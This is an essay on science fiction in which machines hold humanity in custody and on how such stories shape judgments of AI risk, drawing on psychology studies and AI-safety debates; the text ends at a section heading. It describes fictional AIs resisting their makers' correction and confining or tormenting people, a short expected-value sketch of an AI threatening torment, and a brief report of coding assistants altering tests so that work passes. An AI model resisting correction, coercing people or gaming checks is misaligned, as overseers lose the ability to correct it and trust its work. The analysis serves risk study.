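# Stories in which machines keep humanity alive, and their effect on judgments about AI risk

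## What is a machine-custody story, and how could one change a judgment about AI?

A machine-custody story is a work of fiction in which machines hold decisive power over humanity and keep people alive under conditions they did not choose and cannot change. Four stories from this small branch of science fiction about artificial intelligence (AI) often come up in arguments about what advanced AI might do to humanity. Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" appeared in the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* in 1947. Harlan Ellison published the short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" in 1967. Lana and Lilly Wachowski wrote and directed the 1999 film *The Matrix*. "Friendship is Optimal" is a long piece of *My Little Pony* fan fiction that an author using the pen name Iceman posted online in 2012.

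### Which stories count

A story is a machine-custody story if machines have enough power that people can neither overrule nor defeat them, people remain alive, and the machines set the terms on which those people live. These conditions don't specify how comfortable people are, so people may live in luxury they cannot refuse or in torment. The word "custody" fits because it covers a child in care and a patient on a locked ward as well as a prisoner.

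A story in which no humans survive is an extinction story. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), from which the word "robot" comes, is a borderline case. Its robots kill everyone except one man, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. Ellison's story has only five survivors, but its machine keeps them alive on purpose and indefinitely, while Čapek's robots have no way to keep the man alive beyond his natural span.

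*The Terminator* (1984) doesn't fit the definition for a different reason. A soldier from the film's future describes camps where machines kept some people alive to load bodies, which is a grim form of custody, but he also says the human resistance went on to win the war. The film is therefore about a machine uprising that people defeat, and the camps are one episode in it. *The Matrix* (1999) also has rebels, but the machines still hold almost everyone when the film ends.

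Stories about obedient machines, such as the talking ship's computer in *Star Trek*, are not machine-custody stories because the crew gives the orders. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on science fiction about AI and robots, reports the scholar Luke Goode's argument that such fiction encourages people to think AI must either serve us or make us its servants. Machine custody fits neither option well, because a machine that guards people from every danger has no need of their labour, and they cannot order it to stop.

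### Four terms from the study of AI risk

An *objective* is the goal or rule that a machine acts to fulfil. Sometimes a programmer writes it down, as with a chess program that aims at checkmate. Most current AI systems learn theirs through training, in which developers reward some behaviour and discourage other behaviour. The learned objective may differ from the one the developers intended. For example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded whenever its camera detects no dirt may learn to cover the camera.

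A *misaligned AI* is one whose goals differ from what its makers or humanity would want on reflection. The definition includes "on reflection" because people can get exactly what they asked for and regret it. A misaligned AI need not be malicious, or even dangerous. A misaligned chess program, for example, is a nuisance. Researchers worry about misalignment combined with great ability, which is why they are interested in *superintelligence*, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, including those people use to gain and hold power, such as science, planning and persuasion. No existing system fits that definition.

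An *AI takeover* is an event or process after which AI systems, and no longer people, decide what happens to the world. It could be sudden or gradual. The definition leaves open what happens to humanity next. A takeover might end in extinction, in custody, or in machines that take no interest in whoever is left. This makes custody one possible sequel to a takeover, and the chance of it the product of two numbers:

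chance of custody = chance of a takeover × chance that a takeover leads to custody

### What a story can change

A story about machine custody could affect a reader's thinking in at least three ways. It can introduce a new possibility, so that someone who had pictured AI only as a helper or a killer considers a third outcome after reading Williamson. It can change how likely an outcome seems, as when a viewer leaves *The Matrix* thinking that victorious machines would probably keep people rather than kill them. It can also change how good or bad an outcome seems. A reader of Ellison may decide that survival under a machine could be worse than death, without thinking it any more or less likely than before.

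Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for another, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10 percent chance of an AI takeover and a 20 percent chance that a takeover would lead to custody. The overall chance of custody is then 2 percent. If a film persuades this person to raise the 20 percent to 50, the chance of custody rises to 5 percent, and the chance of a takeover that ends some other way, including extinction, falls from 8 percent to 5. The chance of a takeover stays at 10 percent. Whether the person now fears AI more depends on how bad custody seems compared with extinction, and the film may have changed that judgment too. A survey that asked only "How worried are you about AI?" could not separate these effects.

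A story can make people more worried about a risk while making them think they are less likely to experience it. Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, studied *The Day After Tomorrow*, a disaster film in which climate change brings on a new ice age almost overnight. They gave ticket-holders at a cinema in Norwich, England, nearly identical questionnaires before and straight after the film, and obtained 301 complete pairs. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. However, the average answer on how likely viewers were to experience climate change in their own lifetime fell from 5.55 to 5.32, on an eight-point scale from "absolutely impossible" to "absolutely certain".

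Both shifts are small, and the study had no comparison group of people who had not seen the film. In a study like this, respondents may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. That could explain the rise in concern. It explains the fall in perceived likelihood much less well, since few people would guess that a film about a climate disaster was supposed to make climate change seem less likely.

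Eleven of the viewers came to focus groups a month later, and most of them thought the film's events could never happen. One recalled that after watching *28 Days Later*, a horror film, it had taken about a month to stop wondering how to survive if the whole country turned into zombies. This person had kept thinking about the possibility, presumably without believing it any likelier than before.

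Stories can also change judgments about survival. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed American households two weeks before the broadcast of *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and again afterwards. In the second survey, nuclear war was more on people's minds, and their estimates of its probability had shifted. They also rated their chances of surviving such a war lower and had less wish to survive it. That last measure is the closest in this research to the question custody stories raise, because it concerns whether living on would be worth it.

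Many of the changes appeared across the whole sample, including people who had not watched the film, and Schofield and Pavelchak suspected that the public controversy around it had contributed. If so, a story can affect people who know it only by reputation, which makes it harder to measure the influence of a film as famous as *The Matrix* by comparing people who have seen it with people who have not.

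### The availability heuristic

Psychologists have usually proposed two ways a story might change beliefs. One is through the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut that Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named and defined in *Availability*. A person uses it when estimating frequency or probability "by the ease with which instances or associations could be brought to mind". The shortcut generally works, since common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads when something other than frequency makes a thing easy to recall.

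In their best-known demonstration, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. But words that begin with K are much easier to think of than words with K in third place, and 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of the letters. The median guess was that each letter appeared in first place twice as often as in third. People misjudge causes of death in a similar way. *Availability*, on the website Read the Sequences, describes a 1978 study whose subjects thought homicide was a more common cause of death than suicide, although suicide was twice as common. They probably thought so because people talk more about murders.

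AI takeovers can't be counted the way letters or deaths can. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event has no record, people try to construct a scenario that leads to it from the present, and judge its likelihood by how easily they can do so and how plausible the result is. The event seems close to impossible if no reasonable scenario comes to mind, and probable if an especially compelling one does. Novels and films supply ready-made scenarios, so they could influence judgments about AI in this way. Tversky and Kahneman made the connection to film themselves, remarking that many people must have found an accidental nuclear war more likely after seeing a film that vividly showed one. That remark appealed to their readers' experience, while the paper's ten studies used questions with correct answers, about subjects such as words, committees and bus stops. Tversky and Kahneman offered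 their account of unique events partly as speculation.

They also speculated that a compelling scenario may make it harder to come up with different ones, especially ones with different endings. If they were right, a person who thinks of *The Matrix* whenever AI comes up could overestimate how likely the film's future is and also fail to imagine others. They expected people to consider only the simplest scenarios, in which one obvious thing changes and most things stay as they are. This is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom later called good-story bias, the overrating of scenarios that make good stories. They also noted that people dwell on extremely good or extremely bad outcomes, which makes those outcomes easier to recall and so makes them seem likelier. A story that changed only how bad custody seemed could therefore also change how likely it seemed, even though the two judgments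 are logically independent.

### Narrative transportation

Availability requires only that a story be memorable, while the other mechanism depends on how absorbed the reader is. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, defined transportation into a story as "an integrative melding of attention, imagery, and feelings". They took the metaphor from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared reading to travelling some distance from home, losing touch with part of what is true there, and returning somewhat changed. Green and Brock gave three reasons why transportation might change beliefs. Absorbed readers argue with the story less. The events feel more like first-hand experience, which strongly shapes attitudes. And readers who grow attached to a character give more weight to what that character believes and undergoes.

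To test the idea, Green and Brock wrote a scale of 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", and gave 97 students a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Students who scored above the median on the scale judged fatal stabbings to be more frequent than those who scored below it, with scores of 11.35 and 10.26 on an index of two questions with eight possible answers each. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it held up when they combined this experiment with two later ones.

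A correlation of this kind could also arise if people who already think the world is violent find a violent story more absorbing. To check, Green and Brock recorded 50 students' beliefs five to nine weeks before they read the story, and those beliefs did not predict absorption. In another experiment, they told some readers to look out for words too difficult for a fourth-grader (aged nine or ten). Those readers were less absorbed, and their beliefs agreed less with the story. This is better evidence of a causal effect than the correlation, but it only tests reduced absorption. In *Narrative Transportation*, a review of later research, Green and Appel (2024) conclude that instructions can reduce absorption but that nobody has managed to raise it above its ordinary level.

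Green and Brock also told some of the 97 students that the story was a newspaper report and the others that it was fiction. The two groups were equally absorbed, and their beliefs afterward were similar. According to Green and Appel, most later studies have also found that the label makes no difference to absorption. So knowing that Ellison or the Wachowskis made a story up may protect readers from its influence less than one would expect.

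Readers do not believe everything they read. Pintér finds that science fiction's influence on what lay people think about AI is uneven and depends heavily on context. Green and Appel draw a distinction from experiments by Gerrig and Deborah Prentice: readers are much more likely to accept claims that are not tied to a story's setting than details of its invented world. Viewers of a political drama may form opinions about the issues in it without believing that its president holds office. A viewer of *The Matrix* will not conclude that the year is 2199, but may well keep the general idea that machines which defeated humanity would have some use for the people left alive.

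## How does "With Folded Hands" get from a duty to protect people to confining them?

The machines in "With Folded Hands" do not need the people they guard. They are small black robots called humanoids, and a single mechanical brain on the distant planet Wing IV sees and acts through them. They follow one rule, the Prime Directive, written on their name plates: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." Soon after they open a showroom in the town of Two Rivers, they are running its bank and rebuilding its houses, and the main character, Underhill, has to call one of them to get into his own bathroom.

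Underhill sells an older, clumsier kind of robot, and for several pages the story is about a small dealer facing a better-financed competitor. The takeover happens through ordinary commerce, and Williamson makes each stage follow from the Directive.

### The steps of the takeover

In the version printed in *Astounding Science Fiction* (1947), a humanoid greets Underhill by name in the new showroom and offers him a free trial at home, with no payment down. It also says it is time to discuss liquidating his business. The humanoids plan to put a unit in every home in the city on these terms, because they expect the trial to make most people glad to sign up for good. One of Underhill's salesmen soon resigns, saying his new humanoid has told him he doesn't have to work any more. Underhill's wife, Aurora, accepts a trial while he is out. By evening the machine has cleaned the house, given their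 daughter her music lesson, done Aurora's hair and cooked the most elaborate dinner Underhill can remember. He tries to persuade Aurora to send it away, but gives in when he sees she is about to cry.

All of this is service, and the Directive sets no limit on how much service is enough. The service also ruins competitors, because nobody can sell against a better product that costs nothing. A customer wants a refund for the android she bought last week. The humanoids make a large deposit at the bank, and the cashier then tells Underhill that the bank can no longer finance him. In the version reprinted, with small changes of wording, in Sam Moskowitz's anthology *Doorway Into Time*, Underhill spends his last cash on a stock of toys, then finds the humanoids giving toys away. Humanoids soon staff the bank and file for his bankruptcy. The judges and lawyers all have humanoid assistants by then,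 so the case takes a few days, and a humanoid on a bulldozer knocks down his shop.

Meanwhile the humanoids ask people to sign over their property in exchange for lifelong care. The one that brings Underhill the form calls it a legal formality that winds up private business with the least disruption. He answers that he would rather run his own firm, support his family and look after himself. The machine replies that this is impossible under the Prime Directive, since men no longer need to care for themselves. Someone who earns his own living can fail at it, as Underhill has been doing for years, and his wife and children would suffer if the business failed. A machine that must prevent harm therefore has a reason to take away the livelihood of the man it protects. Underhill never signs, but he loses the business anyway.

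The humanoids then begin to restrict anything they consider dangerous. When Underhill drives through a red light, a humanoid helping the police pulls him over. It explains, without punishing him, that driving is much too dangerous for human beings, that every car will soon have a humanoid driver, and that police will be unnecessary once everyone is "completely supervised". At home the humanoids install doors, windows and bath taps that only they can work, because a person might fall out of a window or drown himself. They take away his son's darts, the family's archery set and the tools in his workshop. When Underhill bitterly asks whether they will supply wooden blocks instead, they reply that wooden blocks are dangerously hard and can splinter, but that plastic ones are available. *Perfect Servants* (Stoddard, 2006), an essay comparing Williamson with Isaac Asimov, adds that Aurora may no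 longer cook, because of the knives and hot surfaces, or read novels, because they are about unhappy people in dangerous situations.

The humanoids are right about the danger behind each of these bans. People do fall out of windows and get hurt doing archery. The humanoids leave out only what people lose when they give up such activities.

Aurora's lodger, a sick old scientist named Sledge, knows where this leads because he designed the humanoids. He tells Underhill that a stranger once crossed radioactive mountains on Wing IV to kill him. The humanoids overpowered the man and rushed him to an operating room. When Sledge next saw him, the man had a silly grin. He remembered his own name but not the attempt, and he kept whispering that he liked them. The humanoids told Sledge that many others had needed "brain surgery, drugs, and hypnosis" to be happy under the Directive.

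The Directive mentions only harm, but the humanoids talk from the start about happiness as well as safety, so they evidently count unhappiness as a harm. On Wing IV, the protection itself made people unhappy. The humanoids could have fixed this by relaxing the protection or by altering the people. Relaxing it would have allowed injuries again, so they altered the people. From then on, they took a complaint only as a sign that someone needed treatment.

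### Where guarding overrides obeying

"Obey" comes before "guard" in the Directive, but the wording doesn't settle which takes priority when the two conflict. In practice the humanoids obey orders that make no difference. When Underhill shouts at one to get out of his office, it leaves, but it has already put the form on his desk. When he orders another out of his house, it stays, because Aurora accepted the trial and only she can end it. He asks for door knobs, and it tells him that human beings have no need to open doors.

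A humanoid assures Underhill that the humanoids cannot injure anyone "unless to prevent greater injury to another". They decide for themselves when an injury meets that condition, but even so, the exception doesn't cover operating on an unhappy man for his own sake. Williamson doesn't explain how they reconcile the surgery with the rule, but presumably they regard the surgery as care.

Sledge is the clearest test of the humanoids' obedience. He had written an exemption for himself into the machines, so that they must not interfere with his freedom, touch him or enter the place where he is unless he asks. After the attempt on his life he toured the planet and found people sitting idle in luxury. The humanoids had declared most active sports too dangerous, forbidden science because laboratories can produce new dangers, and put every possible means of suicide out of reach. Sledge went back to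 change the Directive so that people could risk their lives if they pleased. Because this threatened the Directive itself, the humanoids set his exemption aside. They followed him into the control tower, carried him off to a ship and told him that he had become as dangerous as any other man. Away from the tower they still honour the exemption, and decades later they cannot enter his rooms above Underhill's garage unless he asks.

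Sledge had caused this himself, for good reasons. Years earlier he had published a few pages of physics that looked harmless but turned out to describe a weapon, and the war that followed killed nearly everything on his planet. Politicians then wanted his new robots for further wars, so he built the central brain to protect the Directive from any human interference. When he later had second thoughts, the brain treated him as it would a warlord. Resistance also made the confinement tighter. The humanoids concluded from an attempt to kill Sledge that their defences were still too weak, and prepared to move the whole population to other planets.

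Sledge and Underhill secretly build a device to destroy the central brain from a distance. Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands* summarises the ending, in which the device doesn't work and the humanoids force the dying Sledge to accept medical care. Underhill visits him in hospital and finds him healthier, and the humanoids say a brain tumour had made him believe he was their creator. On the way home, Underhill insists to his humanoid driver that he is perfectly happy, because he knows what the humanoids do to people who aren't, and he sits with his hands folded on his knees.

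### A toy example

The humanoids care about one thing and count everything else as worthless. One might think that the remedy is to include freedom among a machine's goals, but that may not be enough. Suppose a machine must choose one of three policies for a town. It can leave people alone, advise them about dangers, or confine them. Each policy leads to some number of injuries and leaves people some amount of free activity, and the machine picks the one with the highest score:

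score = −injuries + w × free activity

The weight the machine gives to freedom, w, is the number of injuries it would accept to preserve one unit of free activity.

| Policy | Injuries | Free activity | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave people alone | 100 | 100 | −100 | −50 | 0 |
| Advise them | 60 | 95 | −60 | −12.5 | 35 |
| Confine them | 1 | 5 | −1 | 1.5 | 4 |

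When w, the weight on freedom, is 0, the machine behaves like a humanoid and confines everyone. At w = 0.5 it takes freedom into account but still confines them. Advice scores higher than confinement only when w is above about 0.66, and comfortably higher at w = 1. Leaving people alone scores best only when w is above 8. So an objective can include a value but give it too little weight to prevent custody, and a designer who checked only that the formula mentioned freedom would miss the problem.

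Giving freedom the right weight doesn't help if the machine measures freedom badly. Sledge says that people on Wing IV could still take up a hobby, play cards or go for a walk in the park while the humanoids watched. Suppose the machine counts these as free activity and credits confinement with 60 units of freedom when the true figure is 5. At w = 1, confinement scores 59 and beats advice, which scores 35.

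What a machine does also depends on the options it has. Underhill's androids can barely set a table, so they couldn't confine anyone whatever their objective was. If confinement is removed from the options, a machine with w = 0 chooses advice. It would look considerate, and its makers might not discover that it placed no value on freedom until it could run the town. The numbers are invented, so the example isn't evidence of how likely this is, but it shows that a machine could end up confining people without malice or a mistake in its reasoning.

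### The story's origins, and the novel's different ending

Williamson discussed the story's origins in the mid-1980s, in *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991). He wrote it immediately after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had just begun to haunt Americans, and it grew out of a general feeling that technologies developed "with the best intentions" might prove disastrous in the long run. Sledge's harmless-looking physics paper is an obvious parallel. The particular idea came from an abandoned fragment about an astronaut whose robot companion could stand extremes of heat, gravity and radiation that he could not. In his notes, Williamson described the theme as a perfect machine that would prove perfectly destructive.

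Much later Williamson noticed a more personal source for the story. He spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the mountains of northern Mexico, where his mother, afraid of scorpions, mountain lions and kidnappers, kept him in his crib long after he needed to crawl. He felt trapped by people he couldn't hate because he loved them, and he believed this had left him with a "deep seated distrust of benevolent protection". When McCaffery suggested the humanoids could stand for any protection that becomes constrictive, even a seat belt, Williamson agreed. Stoddard reads them as a symbol of the socialist state, which also takes over every business for the public good.

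The story is limited as evidence about AI, because Williamson wasn't trying to forecast how computers would behave, and readers may find it convincing because of their experiences with parents or governments. However, any protector, including an AI, could have the fault he dramatised, which is giving no weight to the wishes of the people it protects.

John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, accepted the story and urged Williamson to look into the work of Joseph Rhine, who was studying supposed psychic powers at Duke University. This led to a sequel, which the magazine serialised in 1948 and which became a book, *The Humanoids*, in 1949. Monsen (2007), a review in a libertarian science fiction newsletter, outlines the plot. The humanoids arrive on another planet and give unhappy people Euphoride, a drug that returns them to the mental state of childhood. A scientist named Forester joins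 a band of psychics who plan to reprogram the machines. His colleague Ironsmith accepts the humanoids cheerfully and, oddly, faces none of the restrictions they place on everyone else.

The psychics want to add a clause to the Directive so that humanoids could serve or defend a man only at his own command, and could never restrain him against his will, "for men must be free". In the toy example, this would rule out confinement whatever the value of w. The clause is a better remedy than a larger weight because nobody has to decide how many injuries a unit of freedom is worth. But it depends on people's commands being their own. Aurora asked for her humanoid, and a patient on Euphoride would presumably ask for whatever the humanoids suggested.

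The plan goes wrong, and readers disagree about what the ending means. Williamson intended a tragedy in which the humanoids learned psychic powers and used them to brainwash everyone, told from the viewpoint of people who now believed they were happy. He considered the published ending ambiguous and unsatisfactory, and recalled that of perhaps 50 newspaper reviews, no two read it the same way. The Kirkus reviewer of *The Humanoids* thought the novel "puts a more hopeful complexion on matters". Stoddard thinks readers can take the ending as an endorsement of the humanoids or as grim irony, like the ending of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The disagreement is understandable, since someone the machines had persuaded and someone whose mind they had altered would both say they were content. "With Folded Hands" avoids the problem by ending with a man who is only pretending to be content.

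### Three relatives

Three other well-known stories reach a similar situation by different routes. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground in separate rooms, where a vast Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation at the touch of a button. They have grown so used to it that they dislike travelling and touching one another, and few want to leave. By the end they worship it. The Machine does sometimes use force. When a man named Kuno gets out to the surface without permission, its repair apparatus drags him back underground. When the Machine breaks down, nobody understands it well enough to repair it, and they die. Forster's people lose their freedom mainly through dependence, which the humanoids also encourage with their free trials. This could happen even if the Machine had no goal or intelligence.

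Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is closer to Williamson's story. Asimov's robots may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They must obey human orders unless these conflict with that law, and they must protect themselves unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two laws. Stoddard points out that these laws amount to nearly the same rule as the Prime Directive. They explicitly rank protection above obedience, as the humanoids do in practice. In the story, four computers called the Machines guide the world's economy and seem to be making small errors. Each error turns out to take money and influence from members of a society that opposes the Machines. The Machines have judged that humanity is best off with them in charge and are quietly removing the opposition.

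People in Asimov's world keep their jobs and can still open their own doors, but they lose the power to choose a different future, a condition that writers on AI risk call disempowerment. Hardly any of them notice, and Asimov presents this as good news. His Machines harm their opponents as little as possible, so his story differs from Williamson's largely in how much the machines count as harm.

In *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones that Joseph Sargent filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the machine uses threats instead of persuasion. The United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles and seals it off from all interference, so that no human panic or error can start a war. Colossus joins forces with its Soviet counterpart, demands obedience, and uses its weapons when people resist. It prevents war, as its makers asked, by ruling the world. Like Sledge, its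 makers had protected their machine against tampering by bad people and so could not correct it themselves. Unlike the humanoids, Colossus takes little interest in protecting individuals from injury, and it lets people drive and smoke as long as they obey.

### Would a superintelligence misread its makers so crudely?

A natural objection to all these stories is that such clever machines would not be so obtuse. Richard Loosemore's conference paper *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) makes this case in detail. The "nanny" comes from a *New Yorker* article by the psychologist Gary Marcus, who imagined an all-powerful computer that is told to maximise human pleasure and responds by putting everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with reward. Loosemore doesn't discuss Williamson, but a humanoid that operates on unhappy people plainly resembles that nanny.

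Loosemore objects that these scenarios give one machine two incompatible traits: it is too intelligent for anyone to stop, yet it believes that kindness to people might involve forcing on them something they violently oppose. If a person suggested such a plan, we would question that person's sanity. Loosemore traces the error to an assumption he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", that a machine that has reached a conclusion will not let any evidence make it doubt its own reasoning. A real superintelligence would know that its concepts were vague, its probabilities uncertain and its searches incomplete. He argues that the scenario works only if the machine answers "I don't care" when its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan is the result of a design error. He expected a machine with such a contradiction in its design to notice it and rebuild itself to take more account of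 context, as human minds do.

Loosemore quotes a reply from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that a machine doesn't stand apart from its code and interpret it kindly, as people imagine, because the code determines what the machine does. Programmers could instruct the machine to satisfy them, but it might do so most fully by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that was supposed to check with its programmers would rewire them before asking. The question is fair, since a firm requirement to ask first would rule the plan out, but intelligence alone would not supply that requirement. Sledge's exemption was a requirement of this kind, and it failed in the control tower because he had ranked protecting the Directive above it.

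The disagreement is about whether a machine that knows what its makers meant will act on that knowledge. People often don't act on similar knowledge. Those who have studied biology know that sexual desire evolved because it led to offspring, but this gives them no reason to stop using contraception. Similarly, in the toy example, telling a machine with w = 0 that its makers prefer advice would add to its knowledge without changing any of its scores.

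The humanoids fit this reply better than they fit Loosemore's description of a machine that misunderstands. Sledge never meant the Directive "to be applied so thoroughly", and when he tried to change it, they stopped him. It would not have helped him much if the humanoids had admitted they were fallible. They might have become less sure that archery is dangerous or that the surgery works, but they would not have doubted that danger is what matters. His protest would have counted as evidence of an error only if their objective had referred to what he intended, and "guard men from harm" does not. By contrast, CelestAI, the machine in "Friendship is Optimal", goes wrong because of a much narrower condition in its instructions, and the story's author later doubted its picture of AI.

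Loosemore and Yudkowsky were arguing about machines that nobody had built. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now provide some evidence, because they learn a great deal about ordinary intentions from the text they train on. If asked how to keep an elderly father from falling, a model will suggest handrails and better lighting, not tying him to his bed, and it can explain why not. This makes it much less plausible that an advanced AI would confine people because it lacked common sense, and Loosemore was largely right about that. The models also give a little support to his view of how an AI would behave, because they usually do what people mean.

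However, they do so largely because their developers trained them to, using people's judgments of their answers. Yudkowsky's side would expect this, whereas Loosemore predicted a machine that corrects itself once it notices a contradiction. Where training rewards something else, a machine can understand what people want and still do something different. Programmers have caught AI coding assistants altering a program's tests when asked to repair the program itself, even though the same assistants can say, if asked, that the user didn't want this.

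Understanding people also doesn't settle how much weight to give their freedom. A care home, an insurance company and a resident who likes to walk alone would each choose a different weight, though all of them understand the word "safe". A developer who trained a system mainly on reports of injuries might give freedom a low weight without anyone noticing, however well the system understood what people say. Today's language models also can't run a town, so confinement isn't an option in most of what they do. Their good behaviour under those conditions is much better evidence about what they understand than about what they would do with the humanoids' power.

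## Why does the machine in "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" keep five people alive?

AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's story, keeps five people alive so it can hurt them, whereas the humanoids confine people for what they consider people's own good. The story first ran in the American science fiction magazine IF in 1967. Ted, one of the five, narrates it from inside the machine.

### What AM does

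AM began as three military computers, which China, Russia and the United States built underground when a third world war grew too complex for people to manage. The computers grew until they extended through the whole planet. One day AM "woke up", linked them into a single mind and used their military data to kill everyone except four men and one woman, whom it took below ground.

The story opens in the 109th year of their captivity. AM has kept them at the age they were when it took them, and it stops them from killing themselves. It starves them for months without letting them die, and it changes their bodies and minds. Benny was a brilliant professor, and AM has made him half ape. When he tries to climb out, it destroys his eyes. Gorrister was a peace campaigner, and AM has made him care about almost nothing.

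The five walk to distant ice caverns because one of them, Nimdok, believes there is canned food there. They find the cans, but AM has given them nothing to open them with. Benny, mad with hunger, starts to eat Gorrister's face. Ted realises that AM will let this continue, because Gorrister will not die of it. He picks up a fallen icicle and kills Benny and Gorrister, while Ellen kills Nimdok, and then Ted kills Ellen. AM does not react in time to stop the killings, and it cannot revive the dead.

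In the magazine text, AM can heal and preserve people but can't bring them back from the dead, and Ted's plan works only because of that limit. Some retellings get this wrong, such as The Bedlam Files' admiring review, *I Have No Mouth And I Must Scream*, which describes captives who never stay dead for long. After Ted's plan succeeds, AM makes sure he can't use that limit again. Some hundreds of years later, as far as Ted can tell, he is a soft, legless thing with no mouth, unable to harm himself. AM has left his mind intact and slows his sense of time so much that a single word takes him ten months. Like the humanoids after the attempt on Sledge's life, AM responds to resistance by tightening its control.

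### Hatred, and nothing else to do

AM keeps five people alive to punish them forever, because killing nearly everyone else in a rage left it just as trapped as before. People had accidentally given it a mind that it had no way to use, so it could think but could not travel, wonder or belong anywhere. Early on, Ted says that none of the five knew why AM had saved anyone, why it had chosen them, or why it spent its time tormenting them. He learns the reason after AM enters his mind and tells him how much it hates humanity. In a later wording, which LitCharts quotes, AM has creativity but can do nothing with it. Ellison compared AM to an unloved child whose family pays it no attention.

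AM torments people endlessly because it hates them and because, as Ted puts it, they "were all he had to do with his forever time". A machine that hated people but had other interests might kill them all, and one that was only idle might find another pastime.

Ted is an unreliable narrator, however. He insists that AM never tampered with his mind, but he says so during a passing fit of paranoia about his companions. He also gets his account of AM's motive while AM is inside his head, so it may be what AM wants him to believe. That account doesn't explain why AM chose these five people. According to SF Encyclopedia's *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, this became the central question of the 1995 computer game that Ellison co-designed.

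The story gives a weak explanation for the machine's hatred. Ted attributes it to an innate loathing that all machines have always felt for their makers, a premise that the story's events do not establish. Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction*, a blog post about the story, notes that many neuroscientists think consciousness may not require biological tissue. If they are right, a computer could have experiences, but what it would want would still be an open question.

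AM also behaves more like an angry person than a system pursuing an objective. A machine trying to maximize human suffering would not have begun by killing several billion people it could have tormented.

### What a real system would need

AM keeps the five people alive because its goal requires living victims. To do the same, a real system would need a goal that refers to human suffering, and that goal would have to survive any retraining by its developers and any changes the system made to itself. A system that caused suffering only as a side effect, for example by poisoning the air while making steel, would have no reason to keep people alive, and their suffering would end when they died.

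The system would also need the means to prolong life. AM halts ageing, mends crushed bodies and sustains people who have not eaten for months. Medicine cannot yet do any of this, and the longest well-documented human life lasted 122 years. A superintelligence might discover how to do these things, or it might simulate people on computers and not need bodies.

Finally, the machine would need to have no better use for the resources. Keeping five prisoners takes almost none of a planet-sized machine's resources, so even a mild preference for their suffering might be enough. Tormenting billions would compete with its other goals. AM has no other goals to pursue, although this part of the story is not entirely convincing, because a machine that can produce earthquakes and a giant bird at will could presumably build a rocket and leave Earth.

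All these conditions must hold at once, so the outcome can be no more likely than the least likely of them. The requirement that the AI have a goal about suffering seems the hardest to meet, since most goals an AI might end up with don't involve it.

### Suffering on an astronomical scale

Researchers who worry about futures worse than extinction usually speak of suffering risks, or s-risks. *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) defines them as events that would cause astronomical amounts of suffering, far more than there has been in the whole history of life on Earth. It distinguishes them from existential risks, which would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruin its potential. An existential catastrophe that left the universe empty would involve no suffering, and a flourishing civilisation whose computers ran vast numbers of programs that could suffer would be an s-risk but, on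 some views, not an existential catastrophe.

AM's treatment of its captives is not an s-risk by this definition. Tormenting five people for 109 years adds up to 545 person-years, the same total that 545 prison inmates serve in one year. Ellison shows how intense one person's suffering could be and how long it could last, but s-risks are mainly about how many suffer.

The story better fits the term "hyperexistential risk", which Yudkowsky uses in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a page on the online reference work Arbital, for any advanced AI whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Killing almost everyone and then torturing the remaining five meets that description, and the page uses the title of Ellison's story as the name for such a scenario. Neither Baumann's FAQ nor Brian Tomasik's essay on how attempts to give AI human values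 could backfire mentions Ellison. Their examples are factory farms, wild animals, simulated minds and dictators.

Most s-risks don't depend on anyone wanting to cause harm. In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) calls suffering that is a by-product of some other activity "incidental" and suffering inflicted on purpose "agential", and he adds a category for suffering from natural processes, such as that of wild animals. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which concentrates on s-risks from AI, also separates incidental s-risks from intentional harm. Only the intentional kind resembles what AM does, and writers on the subject describe several ways it could happen without a machine that spontaneously hates people.

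### Threats

An AI that wants something from a government, or from another AI that cares about people, could commit to tormenting people unless it gets its way. The victims would matter to the threatening AI only because they matter to the other side.

Some invented numbers show why such a threat could be worth making even if it usually fails. Suppose the AI gains 100 if the other side gives in, loses 5 if it has to carry out the threat, and expects the other side to give in with probability *p*. The threat is then worth

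100*p* − 5(1 − *p*)

which is positive whenever *p* is above about 4.8 percent. A threat that failed 19 times out of 20 would still pay, and each failure would end in torment. Against an opponent that was certain never to give in, the same threat would only lose 5, so a firm and well-known policy of refusal is a defence. The calculation assumes that the AI really does carry out failed threats. At that point it has nothing left to gain from doing so, and it would need some binding commitment, or a reputation to protect.

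Yudkowsky's page raises a related worry that an AI that has learned human values completely could identify the worst possible outcome by those values. Anyone who wanted to extort something from the AI would then know what to threaten. Baumann lists escalating conflict among the sources of s-risk but gives no probability for it. He also points out that when someone causes suffering on purpose, we can't rely on the common argument that suffering will decline because humans care about it at least a little and technology will make it easier to avoid.

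AM makes no threats, because it has killed everyone it could have bargained with.

### A goal with its sign reversed

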